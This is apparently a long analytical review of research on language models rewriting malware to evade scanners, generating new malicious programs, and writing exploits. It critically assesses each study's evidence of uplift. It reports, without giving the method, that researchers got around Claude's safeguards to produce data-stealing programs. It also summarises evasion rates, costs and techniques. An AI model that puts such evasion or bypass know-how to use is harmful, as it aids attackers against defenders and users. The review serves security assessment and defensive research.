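The language model did slightly worse than Malguise on Fungus and better on the other three programs. The researchers report an average advantage of about 3.8 percentage points, but that leaves out Fungus. Over all four programs, the average is about 2.4 points, or fewer than two scanners out of 70. On Hybrid Analysis, the model did better on all four, by 3 points on average. The researchers call the improvements marginal.

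Differences this small could easily come from how the comparison was set up. Each LLMalMorph figure is an average over 54 to 84 variants, whereas each Malguise figure comes from one file, so one unlucky result could shift a Malguise figure by several points. An attacker could also make many variants and keep the working one that best evaded detection, which would favour LLMalMorph unless Malguise got the same number of attempts. But LLMalMorph had the source code and an expert to repair its mistakes, and its averages for Conti and Babuk consist largely of variants that probably didn't work.

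The two programs also had different goals. Malguise's search was optimized to evade MalGraph, not commercial scanners, while LLMalMorph did not target any particular detector. The comparison therefore shows that the model's variants were about as hard for commercial scanners to detect as files built to evade MalGraph.

### Malicious scripts

Many scripts need no compiler because another program, such as a web browser, runs them directly from their text. Any visitor to a phishing page, for example, can read its JavaScript. An attacker who wants to rewrite someone else's script therefore usually already has the source code, and far less can go wrong between rewriting it and running it than with a compiled program.

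Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had a language model rewrite a few hundred malicious scripts step by step for its late-2024 study *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*. After each step, a separate tool simulated what the script would do, and the team discarded any version whose behaviour had changed. By the end, Unit 42's own classifier had switched its label from malicious to harmless for 88% of the scripts.

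The team's program had access to the classifier's exact score at every step and kept whichever version lowered it most. A real attacker would rarely have that information about a commercial product. With it, a search that used no language model might also have done well. Unit 42 gives detailed results on other companies' products for only one script. Thirteen products on VirusTotal flagged the original, and none flagged the final version, even four days later. The team says detections also fell significantly for the other scripts, but gives no figures.

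The study's comparison with existing tools could have measured uplift, but it measured entropy, which is how random a text looks. The team ran a random selection of scripts through a popular JavaScript obfuscator and also had the language model rewrite them. The model's versions were close to the originals in entropy, while the obfuscator's were clearly more random. Unit 42 argues that this makes the obfuscator's output easier to recognise, which gives attackers a reason to prefer models.

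This is plausible, because Fleshman and colleagues found that classifiers treated packing itself as a sign of malware. But the team did not report how many of the obfuscated scripts got past its classifier, so we can't tell how much of the 88% the model added and how much the obfuscator would have achieved alone.

A more recent test on scripts has the same gap. In *SecRL-Prune*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and El-Khatib (2026) shrank two small open models further and used them to rewrite one function in each of three malicious scripts. On VirusTotal, the number of scanners that detected the first script fell from 28 of 63 to 12 with one model and 9 with the other. For the second script it fell from 25 to 7 and 6, and for the third from 9 of 62 to 1 with both models. The researchers checked that the rewritten scripts still worked.

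These drops are much larger than most of those in the LLMalMorph experiment. This may be partly because the scripts were short, so one function could make up a large part of the file. But changing only 5% of the third script's lines cut its detections from nine to one, so length can't be the whole explanation. Many of the scanners were presumably matching a small piece of text. An ordinary obfuscator might have removed the same text, but Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues did not test one. Three scripts, two of them from the same malware family, are too few to establish how typical such drops are. The results do suggest that an attacker would not need a large or recent model to get them.

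A script's behaviour is harder to disguise than its code. In *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware*, Roedig, Murphy and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding tool make versions of a script that evaded static rules they had written themselves, but the script's behaviour at run time stayed largely the same.

### Retraining on rewritten scripts

Defenders can use the same models to prepare for rewritten malware. Unit 42 took real phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier, used a model to produce 10,000 rewritten versions, and added these to its classifier's training data. The retrained classifier's detection rate on real malicious scripts from 2022 and later was 10% higher. The team suggests that the extra examples made the classifier rely less on superficial details.

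This result is more useful than most because the testing used later scripts from real attacks. Rullo (2026) notes in *Phantomware* that researchers have judged altered malware almost entirely by how well it evades detection, and have rarely studied whether it makes good training data. In the few studies that did, the training and test files often came from the same attack, so a classifier could do well by learning patterns specific to that attack. Rullo also cites a broader study in which retraining helped in some cases but did not consistently protect against different kinds of attack.

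Unit 42 doesn't give the detection rate before retraining or say whether false alarms rose as well. It also doesn't report how the retrained classifier would do against a repeat of the original attack, which would have shown how long the 88% success rate could last. Versions made with an ordinary obfuscator might have improved the training data too.

### Old classifiers as targets

Some of the highest success rates in this field come from attacks on MalConv and EMBER, two classifiers that researchers have used for years. MalConv, published in 2017, is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. EMBER, published in 2018, is an earlier version of the dataset and classifier that Joyce and colleagues updated in 2025. Both are free and easy to run, and they let researchers compare a new attack with older ones. But they are now poor stand-ins for the products that companies use.

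Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, show how weak EMBER has become. It flagged only 42.1% of their 44,607 malicious files before any were altered, while the 2024 version flagged 97.6%. Of the files EMBER had caught, they then got 98.4% past it using five evasion programs, none built on a language model, but they did not check that the altered files still worked. None of the programs could evade more advanced classifiers within a reasonable time and file size, and success against EMBER did not carry over well to the leading antivirus products.

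The evasion rate of one of those programs, MAB-Malware, depends heavily on the detector. According to figures collected in *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026), its developers reported evasion rates of 97.7% against MalConv and 74.7% against EMBER, but only 32% to 48% against three leading antivirus products. A language model that evades MalConv 98% of the time is therefore doing about as well as a program that uses no language model, and against a detector that is very easy to evade.

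He, Yan and colleagues (2025) got 98.62% of 2,036 malicious Windows files past MalConv, a malware detector. Their short paper, *From Large Language Models to Adversarial Malware*, appeared at ISSTA, a conference on software testing. The language model chose which of seven ready-made edits to apply next, based on a description of the file and the results of earlier attempts. It wrote no code itself, and ordinary software made each edit.

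The researchers compared this with ten attacks that used no language model. The best of them evaded MalConv 99.22% of the time, slightly more often than the language model did, but only 97% of its output files still ran, compared with 100% of the language model's. If broken files were equally common among the detected and undetected files, the older attack would have produced working, undetected files for about 96% of the samples, 2 or 3 points below the language model.

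The model's larger advantage, at least against MalConv, was that it needed fewer queries to the detector. It used 8,808 for the whole set, about four per file, while the most accurate older attack used 30,789 and the older attack with the fewest queries used 22,203. This could help attackers in practice, because a security company might notice and block someone who keeps submitting slightly different versions of one file.

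Even this advantage is uncertain. He and colleagues tuned their own method on 200 of the files, whereas the older attacks may not have run at their best. MAB-Malware, for instance, reached only 82% against MalConv in their comparison, below the 97.7% its developers had reported (on different files and under different limits). He and colleagues also did not include the simplest control, choosing among the same seven edits at random.

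In Košťál and Jureček's trials with 200 files, a single query per file got 43.5% past MalConv, and allowing up to three raised this to 94%, which suggests that many of the edits would have worked. They also describe an earlier program whose trained version cut the median number of VirusTotal scanners flagging a file from 54 to 26 out of 65. A version that picked its edits at random did better, cutting the median to 16.

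He and colleagues also submitted 500 of their successful files to VirusTotal and looked at the results from 12 commercial engines that use machine learning on file contents. On average, the engines missed 89.92% of the files. The paper doesn't report how many of the same files the engines missed before the edits, so we can't tell how much the edits helped. One engine missed all 500, but it might have missed them without the edits too. The paper's conclusion that people with minimal technical expertise can now generate such malware has even less support, because the researchers built and ran the system themselves and tested no novices.

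*LLM-Guided Adversarial Executable Malware Generation*, a one-page summary by Kamol, Hong and colleagues from the University of Texas at El Paso, describes an attack on EMBER, a classifier that reads a list of numbers describing each file rather than the file itself. The researchers took 10,000 malicious files and used a standard technique for explaining a classifier's decisions to work out which values in that list would make each file look harmless. They then had to change the real file to match those values, and they gave this task to a language model.

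With the new method, the files that the language model produced had a success rate of 55.1%, about 16 percentage points lower than the 71.4% for MAB-Malware, an older program. The researchers also reported a rate of 87.2%, but that is for the target lists of numbers, which the model could not match exactly when it produced the files. MAB-Malware alters real files, so 55.1% is the comparable figure. All 100 of the files that the team ran in a sandbox executed.

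*LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) describes an attack on Android malware classifiers. So far, the attack has changed only the list of features describing an app, such as the permissions it asks for, and not the app itself. One language model proposed changes to the list, and a second judged the result and guided the next attempt. The best pair of models evaded three classifiers about 97% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% and 80% to 85% for two older methods. The weakest pair evaded them 86% to 91% of the time, which was worse than the better of the older methods, so the advantage depended on the choice of model. After the researchers retrained the classifiers with 200 of the altered examples, the attack's success rate fell by more than 30%.

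## Experiments in generating new malicious code

A language model can also write a malicious program from a description alone, without source code or existing malware. With no original program to compare against, researchers can't measure a change in the detection rate, and a low rate may only mean that the file is new to scanners. To check that the program works, they have to test whether it does the job described rather than whether it copies another program's behaviour. The baseline is any other way of getting a program that is new to scanners, such as writing one by hand or putting known malware through a packer.

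### The same program written 200 times

Malware authors have traditionally produced polymorphic variants with hand-written software. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) measured how much a language model's code varies when it is repeatedly asked for the same program. They used Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, and had to get around its safeguards.

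Each program had to find certain files on a computer, encrypt them and send them to a server, much as data-stealing ransomware does. The model wrote a separate module (a self-contained piece of code) for each job, and a fourth to join them. All the programs were in Lua, a scripting language, so any variation in the code also appeared in the file a scanner would read.

Other instances of the model tested the first three modules, and an ordinary program then ran the finished product to see whether it worked. When a test failed, the model received the error and tried again, whereas in the *LLMalMorph* experiment an expert made such repairs by hand. The process produced 200 programs that passed every test. These tests were stricter than those in most studies, but they show only that the programs worked on an isolated computer with made-up files.

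For the first 100 programs, the researchers described only what the code had to do. For the other 100, they also asked the model to make each program different from the earlier ones.

They measured the differences in two ways. Structural distance compares how two programs are built. Software can represent any program as a tree, in which a loop, for example, is a branch that holds the instructions it repeats. The distance depends on the smallest number of parts that would have to change, appear or disappear to turn one tree into the other:

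*structural distance = changes needed ÷ number of parts in the larger tree*

In an invented example, the larger tree has 200 parts and converting one tree into the other takes 70 changes, so the distance is 0.35. The distance ranges from 0, for identical trees, to 1.

Semantic distance is an attempt to compare what the programs do. A neural network trained on code turns each program into a long list of numbers, which works like an arrow pointing in some direction. Programs that seem to do similar things get arrows that point in similar directions:

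*semantic distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two arrows*

Two arrows that point the same way have a distance of 0. The network never runs the programs, so the distance is an estimate based on their text and does not measure their behaviour.

The average distances between pairs of programs were:

| Module | Structural, no request for variety | Structural, with request | Semantic, no request for variety | Semantic, with request |
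|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.347 | 0.376 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Encrypting them | 0.379 | 0.432 | 0.120 | 0.108 |
| Sending them | 0.241 | 0.257 | 0.171 | 0.099 |
| Joining the modules | 0.085 | 0.384 | 0.025 | 0.144 |

In the first three modules, most of the structural variation appeared without a request for it, and the request added only 7% to 14%. In the joining module, the model wrote almost the same code every time without the request, but with it the average distance was four and a half times as large.

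The encryption module changed more than the averages show. Without the request, 89 of the 100 programs used the same type of cipher. With it, every program had its own design, and even the two most similar had a structural distance of 0.26. Quality also seemed to drop slightly as variety increased. Some of the first 100 file-finding modules included sensible, unrequested precautions, such as a limit on search depth, but these were absent from the second 100.

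The model did not run out of variations within 100 programs. In the group without the request, the average distance between a new file-finding module and all the earlier ones fell only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.34. An attacker might want thousands of versions, and the experiment doesn't show whether the variety would last across that many.

### Can defenders still group the programs?

Security companies receive far more files than their analysts can read, so they use software to group similar ones. An analyst can then study a few files from a group and write a rule that covers the rest. Hortea and colleagues applied a standard clustering method, which forms groups from programs that have several close neighbours and leaves the others ungrouped. When the modules were generated with a request for variety, the method left 93% of the file-finding modules, 88% of the encryption modules and 90%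 of the joining modules ungrouped, but only 2% of the sending modules.

The request for variety doesn't account for all of this, since the method had already left 91% of the file-finding modules ungrouped without it. With the request, the ungrouped share of joining modules rose from 0% to 90%, as expected. The share of sending modules left ungrouped fell from 81% to 2%, because most of them now belonged to two families that sent data in different ways.

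These percentages also depend on how close two programs must be to count as neighbours. The researchers chose that distance separately for each set of modules, to get the clearest groups. For the sending modules, the distance was 0.05 without the request and 0.35 with it, so much of the drop to 2% may come from the larger distance. A security company would probably use one distance for all the files it receives, and might get quite different results.

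Clustering by semantic distance gave almost the opposite result. With the request for variety, the programs formed a single group in three of the four modules. Hortea and colleagues see this as a problem for defenders, because software that relies on such networks could not tell the variants apart. But the similarity might help defenders recognise new versions of known malware, provided that harmless scripts do not fall into the same group. The researchers did not test this, because they compared the malicious programs only with one another.

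### One signature for every complete program

The researchers then looked for signatures, which were runs of code up to ten words or symbols long, excluding runs made up only of the language's standard vocabulary. In each set, with or without the request for variety, one signature caught all 100 complete programs. Every program connected its modules in the same way, however much the code inside them differed. Even when the researchers treated the file-finding and encryption modules as separate files, at most three signatures covered all 100.

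They call this variation "wide but shallow" and conclude that traditional signatures still work against malware written by models. But the experiment supports this only for these 200 programs, not for model-written malware in general, because its design limited how much the code could vary. The researchers specified how each module would communicate with the others so that they would fit together. The signature matched those parts of the code, which the model had little freedom to change.

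A perfect score was also easier to reach than it would be in practice, because the researchers searched for signatures in the same 100 programs that they then counted as caught, and did not measure how often those signatures would flag harmless software. They deliberately left out behavioural detection, so the experiment does not show how the programs would fare against an EDR product. They also did not submit the programs to any antivirus scanner, and none of the distances they measured is a detection rate.

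### What each program cost

Hortea and colleagues put the cost of a working program at $0.41 without the request for variety and $0.73 with it. Most of the difference comes from the request's longer instructions, since the model needed few extra attempts. Each program took at least seven calls to the model, and 79 of the first 100 needed only seven. With the request, that share fell to 63%, but the average number of calls rose only from 7.5 to 7.9. The encryption module caused the most failures.

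Both prices assume a discount for text that the model processed in an earlier call. At the full list price, the programs cost $0.44 and $1.16. These figures are probably still too low, because the cost breakdown seems to include only the calls that wrote code. It covers 419 calls for the first 100 programs and 447 for the second, which exactly match the numbers of code-writing calls. The model made another 326 and 344 calls to test the code. The breakdown also excludes the time that the researchers spent building and supervising the system.

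At about a dollar per program, the model is far cheaper than a programmer hired to write the same code a hundred times. But an attacker who already has one working program can run it through a free packer as often as they like. A hundred of the model's programs would cost roughly $40 to $120, within the price range of the crypting services CyberSeal and Dataprotector, whose customers paid for files meant to get past antivirus products. The experiment shows that a model can produce varied, working code at low cost, but not that it does so more cheaply than existing tools or that the variation is worth more to an attacker.

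### Small models on an ordinary computer

An attacker who runs an open model on their own computer pays no fee per program, and no company can refuse the request or close the account. To see whether this was practical, Hortea and colleagues gave the file-finding task to seven small open models, with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The five smallest never succeeded. The model with half a billion parameters succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, and the largest succeeded in 5.1% (126 of 2,480).

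The code from the largest small model scored higher than Claude's on both measures of distance, but the researchers found stray sentences, calls to functions that do not exist, and unfinished blocks in it. Broken programs differ from one another because they go wrong in different ways, so the higher scores do not show that the model was better at producing variety. It is hard to see how code with such faults could have passed a test, so even 5.1% may be too high.

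Hortea and colleagues conclude that attackers still need the most advanced models, but their test can't establish this, because many open models are far larger than 1.5 billion parameters. Saha and Shukla (2025) got much better results in *MalGEN*, using a system they tested with eight open models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. Success rates ranged from 35% to 81%, and the smallest model reached 52%. However, their test was looser, because they counted a success when the system produced a program file that could run, whereas Hortea and colleagues checked that the code found the right files. The programs were also in Python, a much more common language, which probably made the task easier.

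### New programs on VirusTotal

Saha and Shukla scanned the programs they generated. They wrote 120 descriptions of multi-step attacks and asked every model to carry out each one for both Windows and Linux, which made 1,920 tasks. Splitting the work into planning, writing and assembling the code raised the average success rate from 30% to 51%, and the system produced 977 program files.

On VirusTotal, 45.71% of the files evaded all of the more than 75 engines. Across all 977 files, an average of fewer than 5% of the engines flagged each file. Detection rates were much higher in the *LLMalMorph* experiment, where more than half of the scanners usually still flagged a rewritten program.

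The comparison favors the new programs, because scanners already knew the malware that *LLMalMorph* started from. The 977 files probably escaped detection mainly because they were new. The share of files that raised no alarms was between 43% and 48% for every model, even though the best model produced more than twice as many program files as the worst. If skill at evasion were the cause, the more capable models' files should have escaped detection more often. A human programmer's new files might have done equally well, but Saha and Shukla did not test any.

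Some of the files may also have given antivirus scanners little to detect. Automated analysis found that the most common ability, present in 67.3% of the programs, was scanning, which includes looking for files and collecting information about a computer. Many legitimate programs do the same. About a third showed signs of ransomware. Saha and Shukla did not report whether each program fully carried out its assigned attack, so it is unknown how many of the unflagged files were working malware.

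Behavioural detection caught more of the generated programs. The two researchers ran the programs in a sandbox and gave recordings of their behaviour to seven kinds of machine-learning classifier trained on ordinary malware. The classifiers detected between 63% and 76% of the generated programs, fewer than the 84% to 93% they detected of ordinary malware they had not seen in training. These were simple research classifiers, and Kaya and colleagues found that classifiers that do well in a sandbox can do much worse on real computers.

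### An early test that followed variants for months

A much-cited earlier experiment used GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. For *Impact of ChatGPT Assisted Polymorphic Malware on Antivirus Detection*, Huang, Pa Pa and colleagues (2024) themselves wrote four test programs of at most 96 lines each: a worm (which spreads between computers), a piece of ransomware, a keylogger (which records what someone types) and a program that hides code inside another program's memory. The model rewrote each one 100 times, and 211 of the 400 versions compiled and still did their job. The success rate ranged from 46% for the keylogger to 58% for the worm.

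Saha and Shukla write that about 38% of samples in this work evaded antivirus detection, citing a two-page conference paper, Huang, Pa Pa and Yoshioka's *Exploring the Impact of LLM Assisted Malware Variants on Anti-Virus Detection* (2024). The 38% is not a usable evasion rate, because they do not say whether it is a share of the 400 versions, the 211 working ones or some smaller group, and the full technical report does not contain the figure. The report instead gives separate results for each product and type of malware, from tests on 160 of the working versions.

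Huang and colleagues installed six well-known antivirus products on separate virtual computers and gave each of them 80 variants, 20 of each type, every day for a week. They ran a variant only if the product's scan had missed it. No product caught any of the keyloggers, by scanning or by watching them run. No scan caught the ransomware either, but three products stopped all 20 versions once they started running. Only four of the six products monitored behaviour, so this was a strong result for behavioural detection.

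The researchers then uploaded the 80 variants to VirusTotal and repeated the test about three months later. In the second test, five of the six products caught keyloggers by scanning, though they missed some. On VirusTotal, 38 of 72 engines had flagged the original worm, but at most 10 flagged any given variant when it was first uploaded. After three months, more than half of the worm variants were each flagged by 35 to 40 engines, so the large drop in detection that the model had produced was gone for most of them.

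Huang and colleagues then tested a second set of 80 variants to see how far detection carried over to new versions of the same programs. Two products caught some of the new keyloggers on the first day, but the other four caught none. After the researchers uploaded this set to VirusTotal on the fourth day, more products began to catch the keyloggers and ransomware by scanning. The products were evidently better at recognising particular files than the family those files came from. An attacker could therefore evade some detection again by making new variants, though the researchers did not test whether a packer would do the same.

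The original programs are a weak comparison for three of the four types. Only 6 engines had flagged the original ransomware, 12 the original keylogger and 7 the original program that hides in memory. Because so few engines detected the originals, the low counts for their variants are little evidence of what the model contributed.

### Reliability tests

Some attackers might want malware that requests new code from a model while it is running, a type that Unit 42 has also looked for in real attacks. Nobody would be there to fix mistakes, so the code would have to work the first time. Netskope tested whether it would in *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered*, which Red Hot Cyber covered in December 2025. It had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 write a script to detect whether it was running on a virtual or physical computer. Malware often checks this because a virtual computer may be a sandbox.

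Each model had 20 attempts in each of three settings. According to figures in ThreatCluster's *LLM-generated malware is improving, but don't expect autonomous attacks tomorrow*, the results were:

| Setting | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual computer running VMware | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Virtual desktop in Amazon's cloud | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Physical computer | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

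The 90% success rate on the physical computer is less impressive than it looks, because the right answer there was "not virtual" and a script that always gave that answer would have scored 20 out of 20. In Amazon's cloud, where the script had to recognise a virtual machine, both models nearly always failed. The newer GPT-4 did no better overall than GPT-3.5-Turbo, and with only 20 attempts per setting, the small differences between them could easily be chance.

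Netskope concluded that the code, which came from models that were already old, was too unreliable for real operations. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 wrote much more reliable code, but according to TechRadar's *Experts tried to get AI to create malicious security threats*, its safeguards turned the output into harmless alternatives. The main obstacle was now the developer's restrictions rather than the model's ability. Hortea and colleagues later got around similar restrictions on Claude, and all 200 of their programs worked.

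### A specialised model against an EDR product

Restrictions on commercial models also don't apply to models that people train themselves. In August 2025, Kyle Avery of the security-testing company Outflank presented a small model trained to write malware that evades Microsoft's EDR product, Defender for Endpoint. Slightly more than 8% of its files raised no alert, compared with under 1% for a general model from Anthropic and under 0.5% for one from DeepSeek. According to OODA Loop's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025), the project took Avery three months and cost about $1,500.

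In *Training Specialist Models*, Avery argues that large developers restrict this kind of work and concentrate on broadly useful skills, which leaves an opening for small teams. His result supports that view. A large developer can refuse requests to its own models, but it can't stop someone from specialising an open model on their own equipment. Many criminal groups could also afford the project. Expertise was probably the greater barrier, since Avery tests companies' defences for a living and still needed three months. Safeguards on commercial models may therefore hinder people without such skills more than they hinder specialists.

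Microsoft Defender still raised an alert on about 11 of every 12 files, which the headline "AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender" omits. The percentages also cover only models, so they don't show how often someone with Avery's experience could evade the same version of Defender using existing tools, as Karantzas and Patsakis did against many EDR products in 2021.

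## Tests of exploit writing

Most experiments so far start with a malicious file already on the victim's computer. Some attackers get it there by tricking an employee into opening it, and others use an exploit against software the victim runs.

Writing an exploit and evading detection are different abilities. An attacker might use an exploit to take control of a company's web server, but a file scanner or EDR product can still catch the ransomware they then install. A file that no scanner recognises is also useless to an attacker who can't get it onto the network.

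A new model can be clearly better than its predecessor at exploiting flaws but hardly better at evasion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate rose from 85% to 100% on individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 51% to 52% on evasion tasks. The two sets of tasks may not be equally hard, so these scores don't show that evasion is harder for models.

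### Published and unknown flaws

When a software maker fixes a flaw, it usually publishes a short description, and sometimes other people post working exploit code. An exploit for a published flaw works only on computers that don't have the fix. No fix exists to stop an exploit for a flaw that the maker doesn't know about, often called a zero-day, but someone has to find the flaw first. A model might save an attacker only some time on a published flaw, because the attacker may be able to download an exploit for free. Without a model, exploiting an unknown flaw usually takes a skilled person's work.

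Researchers can't easily build a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) from flaws nobody knows about, so they often use published flaws and withhold the description. *CVE-Bench* (2025) uses 40 published flaws in web applications, all rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. The model attacks an isolated copy of each application, with no security staff watching. In one setting it gets a description of the flaw, and in the other it has to find the flaw by interacting with the application.

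According to scores collected in *CyberEvolver* (2026), the first published success rates, from March 2025, were between 7% and 12.5%, and giving the model a description of the flaw made little difference. By February 2026, OpenAI reported a 90% success rate for GPT-5.3-Codex on a subset of 34 of the 40 tasks. OpenAI used the original version of the benchmark, and auditors had found problems with how that version judged success, so the true rate may be lower. The same problems affected the earlier models' scores, so they probably explain little of the rise. Withholding the description also doesn't ensure that a flaw is new to the model, because the training data may have included information about it.

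### From a crash to a working exploit

The largest of these benchmarks, *CyberGym* (2025), tests only whether a model can trigger a flaw, which an attacker usually has to do before exploiting it. It has 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and the program's source code from before the fix, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The researchers then run the input on the program from before and after the fix. An input that crashes a program may still need much more work before it lets an attacker control the program.

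A model can pass a task without triggering the intended flaw. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a set of results with a pass rate of 85.3%. In 89 tasks the input had triggered something other than the intended flaw, and in another 10 there was too little evidence to tell. Without those passes, the rate was 78.8%. In June 2025, models specialised for software engineering passed at most 2% of the tasks. General models were stronger at the time, so a comparison with that figure exaggerates the progress since.

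In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested the harder second step. The model gets the source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to write a working exploit. To succeed, it must run code it has no permission to run and use that to retrieve a secret. AI judges check that it did so through the flaw it was given. The 898 tasks come from real flaws in ordinary programs, in Chrome's JavaScript engine and in the Linux kernel.

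Wang and colleagues first ran every task with the usual built-in protections switched off, then repeated the successful ones with the protections on:

| Model | Working exploits, protections off | Still working, protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
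| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The protections make a flaw harder to exploit, for example by placing a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory. They stopped 71% of the exploits by Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, and over 80% of those by GPT-5.5. With protections on, the best model therefore exploited about 5% of the 898 flaws. The protections do not detect malware, so even the right-hand column does not measure how well models evade detection.

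The results probably understate what the best models could do at the time. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but in many of these they used a different flaw from the intended one, which would make no difference to an attacker. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours instead of two, it kept finding more exploits. Some models also gave up early or refused. The highest possible score is unknown because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

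GPT-5.5's successful attempts took 50 minutes and cost $23 on average. But an attacker would also have to pay for the failures. The average over all attempts was $34.55, which gives:

*cost per working exploit = $34.55 × 898 attempts ÷ 120 successes ≈ $259*

With the protections on, each success would cost several times as much and require access to a model without safeguards. When the researchers restored OpenAI's normal filters and used ordinary prompts, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts, 88.2% of them before the model had taken any action.

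These scores went out of date within four months. *GPT-6 Astra Security Implications* (Howroyd, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which would be about 380 tasks. All the models that Wang and colleagues tested solved 239 between them, even counting the six-hour runs. OpenAI may have used different time limits, but the gap is large. GPT-6 Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during testing.

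The change was even faster on a smaller benchmark. *ExploitBench* (Lee, 2026) divided the work of exploiting 41 bugs into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. In May, Mythos Preview reached the last step on 18 of the bugs. GPT-5.5 was the only publicly available model to reach it, on one bug. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, according to Howroyd.

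### Attacks on whole networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models since 2023, so its record is longer than that of most benchmarks. Its shorter tasks test skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, at four levels from technical non-expert to expert. The news site DIGIT reported that success at the second level, apprentice, rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, the year a model first completed an expert task. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that the best models in 2024 "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

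AISI also measures progress by how long a task would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, says that the length of task the best models could manage had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of that trend. Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six tasks rated at eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 did so at five of them. AISI had to limit how much text the models could process, because otherwise they succeeded too often for AISI to calculate the length of task they could manage.

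For a more realistic test, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. The model starts with access to the network. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on this range and on a simulated industrial system. Performance improved with more computing power and showed no sign of levelling off. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

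These networks were easier targets than most real ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as saying that the networks lacked defenders and defensive software, and that models were not penalized for actions that would set off an alert. Models therefore did not need to avoid detection. AISI said it planned to add endpoint detection and people responding to incidents.

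AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes its next major range, a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded, also with its safeguards off. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was the best run.

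Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was monitoring or responding to alerts. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the result therefore doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network. A security team might have noticed something during the 15 hours and isolated a machine, or it might have missed everything. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, much as if an attacker already had a foothold.

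The test is strong evidence that the models can find their own way through a fairly secure network, but it provides almost no evidence about evasion. Its result also seems to conflict with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two organisations may define "hardened target" differently, and the unintended head start could account for some of the difference in results.

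### Compared with what attackers already have

Most of these scores compare models only with other models, which is enough to show progress but not uplift.

AISI provides the most direct comparison with skilled people. It timed human experts on over a third of its short tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It has few human timings for the longest tasks, where the newest models stand out most. The 20-hour human time for The Last Ones is also an estimate, and Zero Energy has no human time. Thesis9 notes that the Zero Energy network took people five months to build, not to break into, though some news coverage compared that figure with the model's five hours.

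The benchmarks include exploits made with older methods but don't measure how well attackers would do using those methods. CVE-Bench comes with a working reference exploit for each of its 40 flaws. An attacker who could get such an exploit would need no model, so even a model that scored 100% on these flaws might not raise the attacker's success rate. Wang and colleagues excluded attempts that reproduced a known public exploit. Their scores are therefore a better measure of what the model can do itself, but they don't measure how many of the flaws an attacker could have exploited with public code.

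Automated bug-finding tools are another strong baseline. Fuzzers, the best-known kind, feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it misbehave. The software flaws in CyberGym come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, so a tool without a language model had already found them and produced inputs that triggered them. A model that produces such inputs from a written description may be quicker, but triggering these flaws was already possible without one.

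A model seems more likely to add something when the task is to turn such an input into an exploit. Wang and colleagues write that earlier programs for generating exploits often worked only for particular kinds of flaw, or with some protections off. Skilled people could do better, but the work has remained difficult even for them. However, the researchers tested neither the older programs nor human experts on their 898 tasks, so the size of the difference is unknown.

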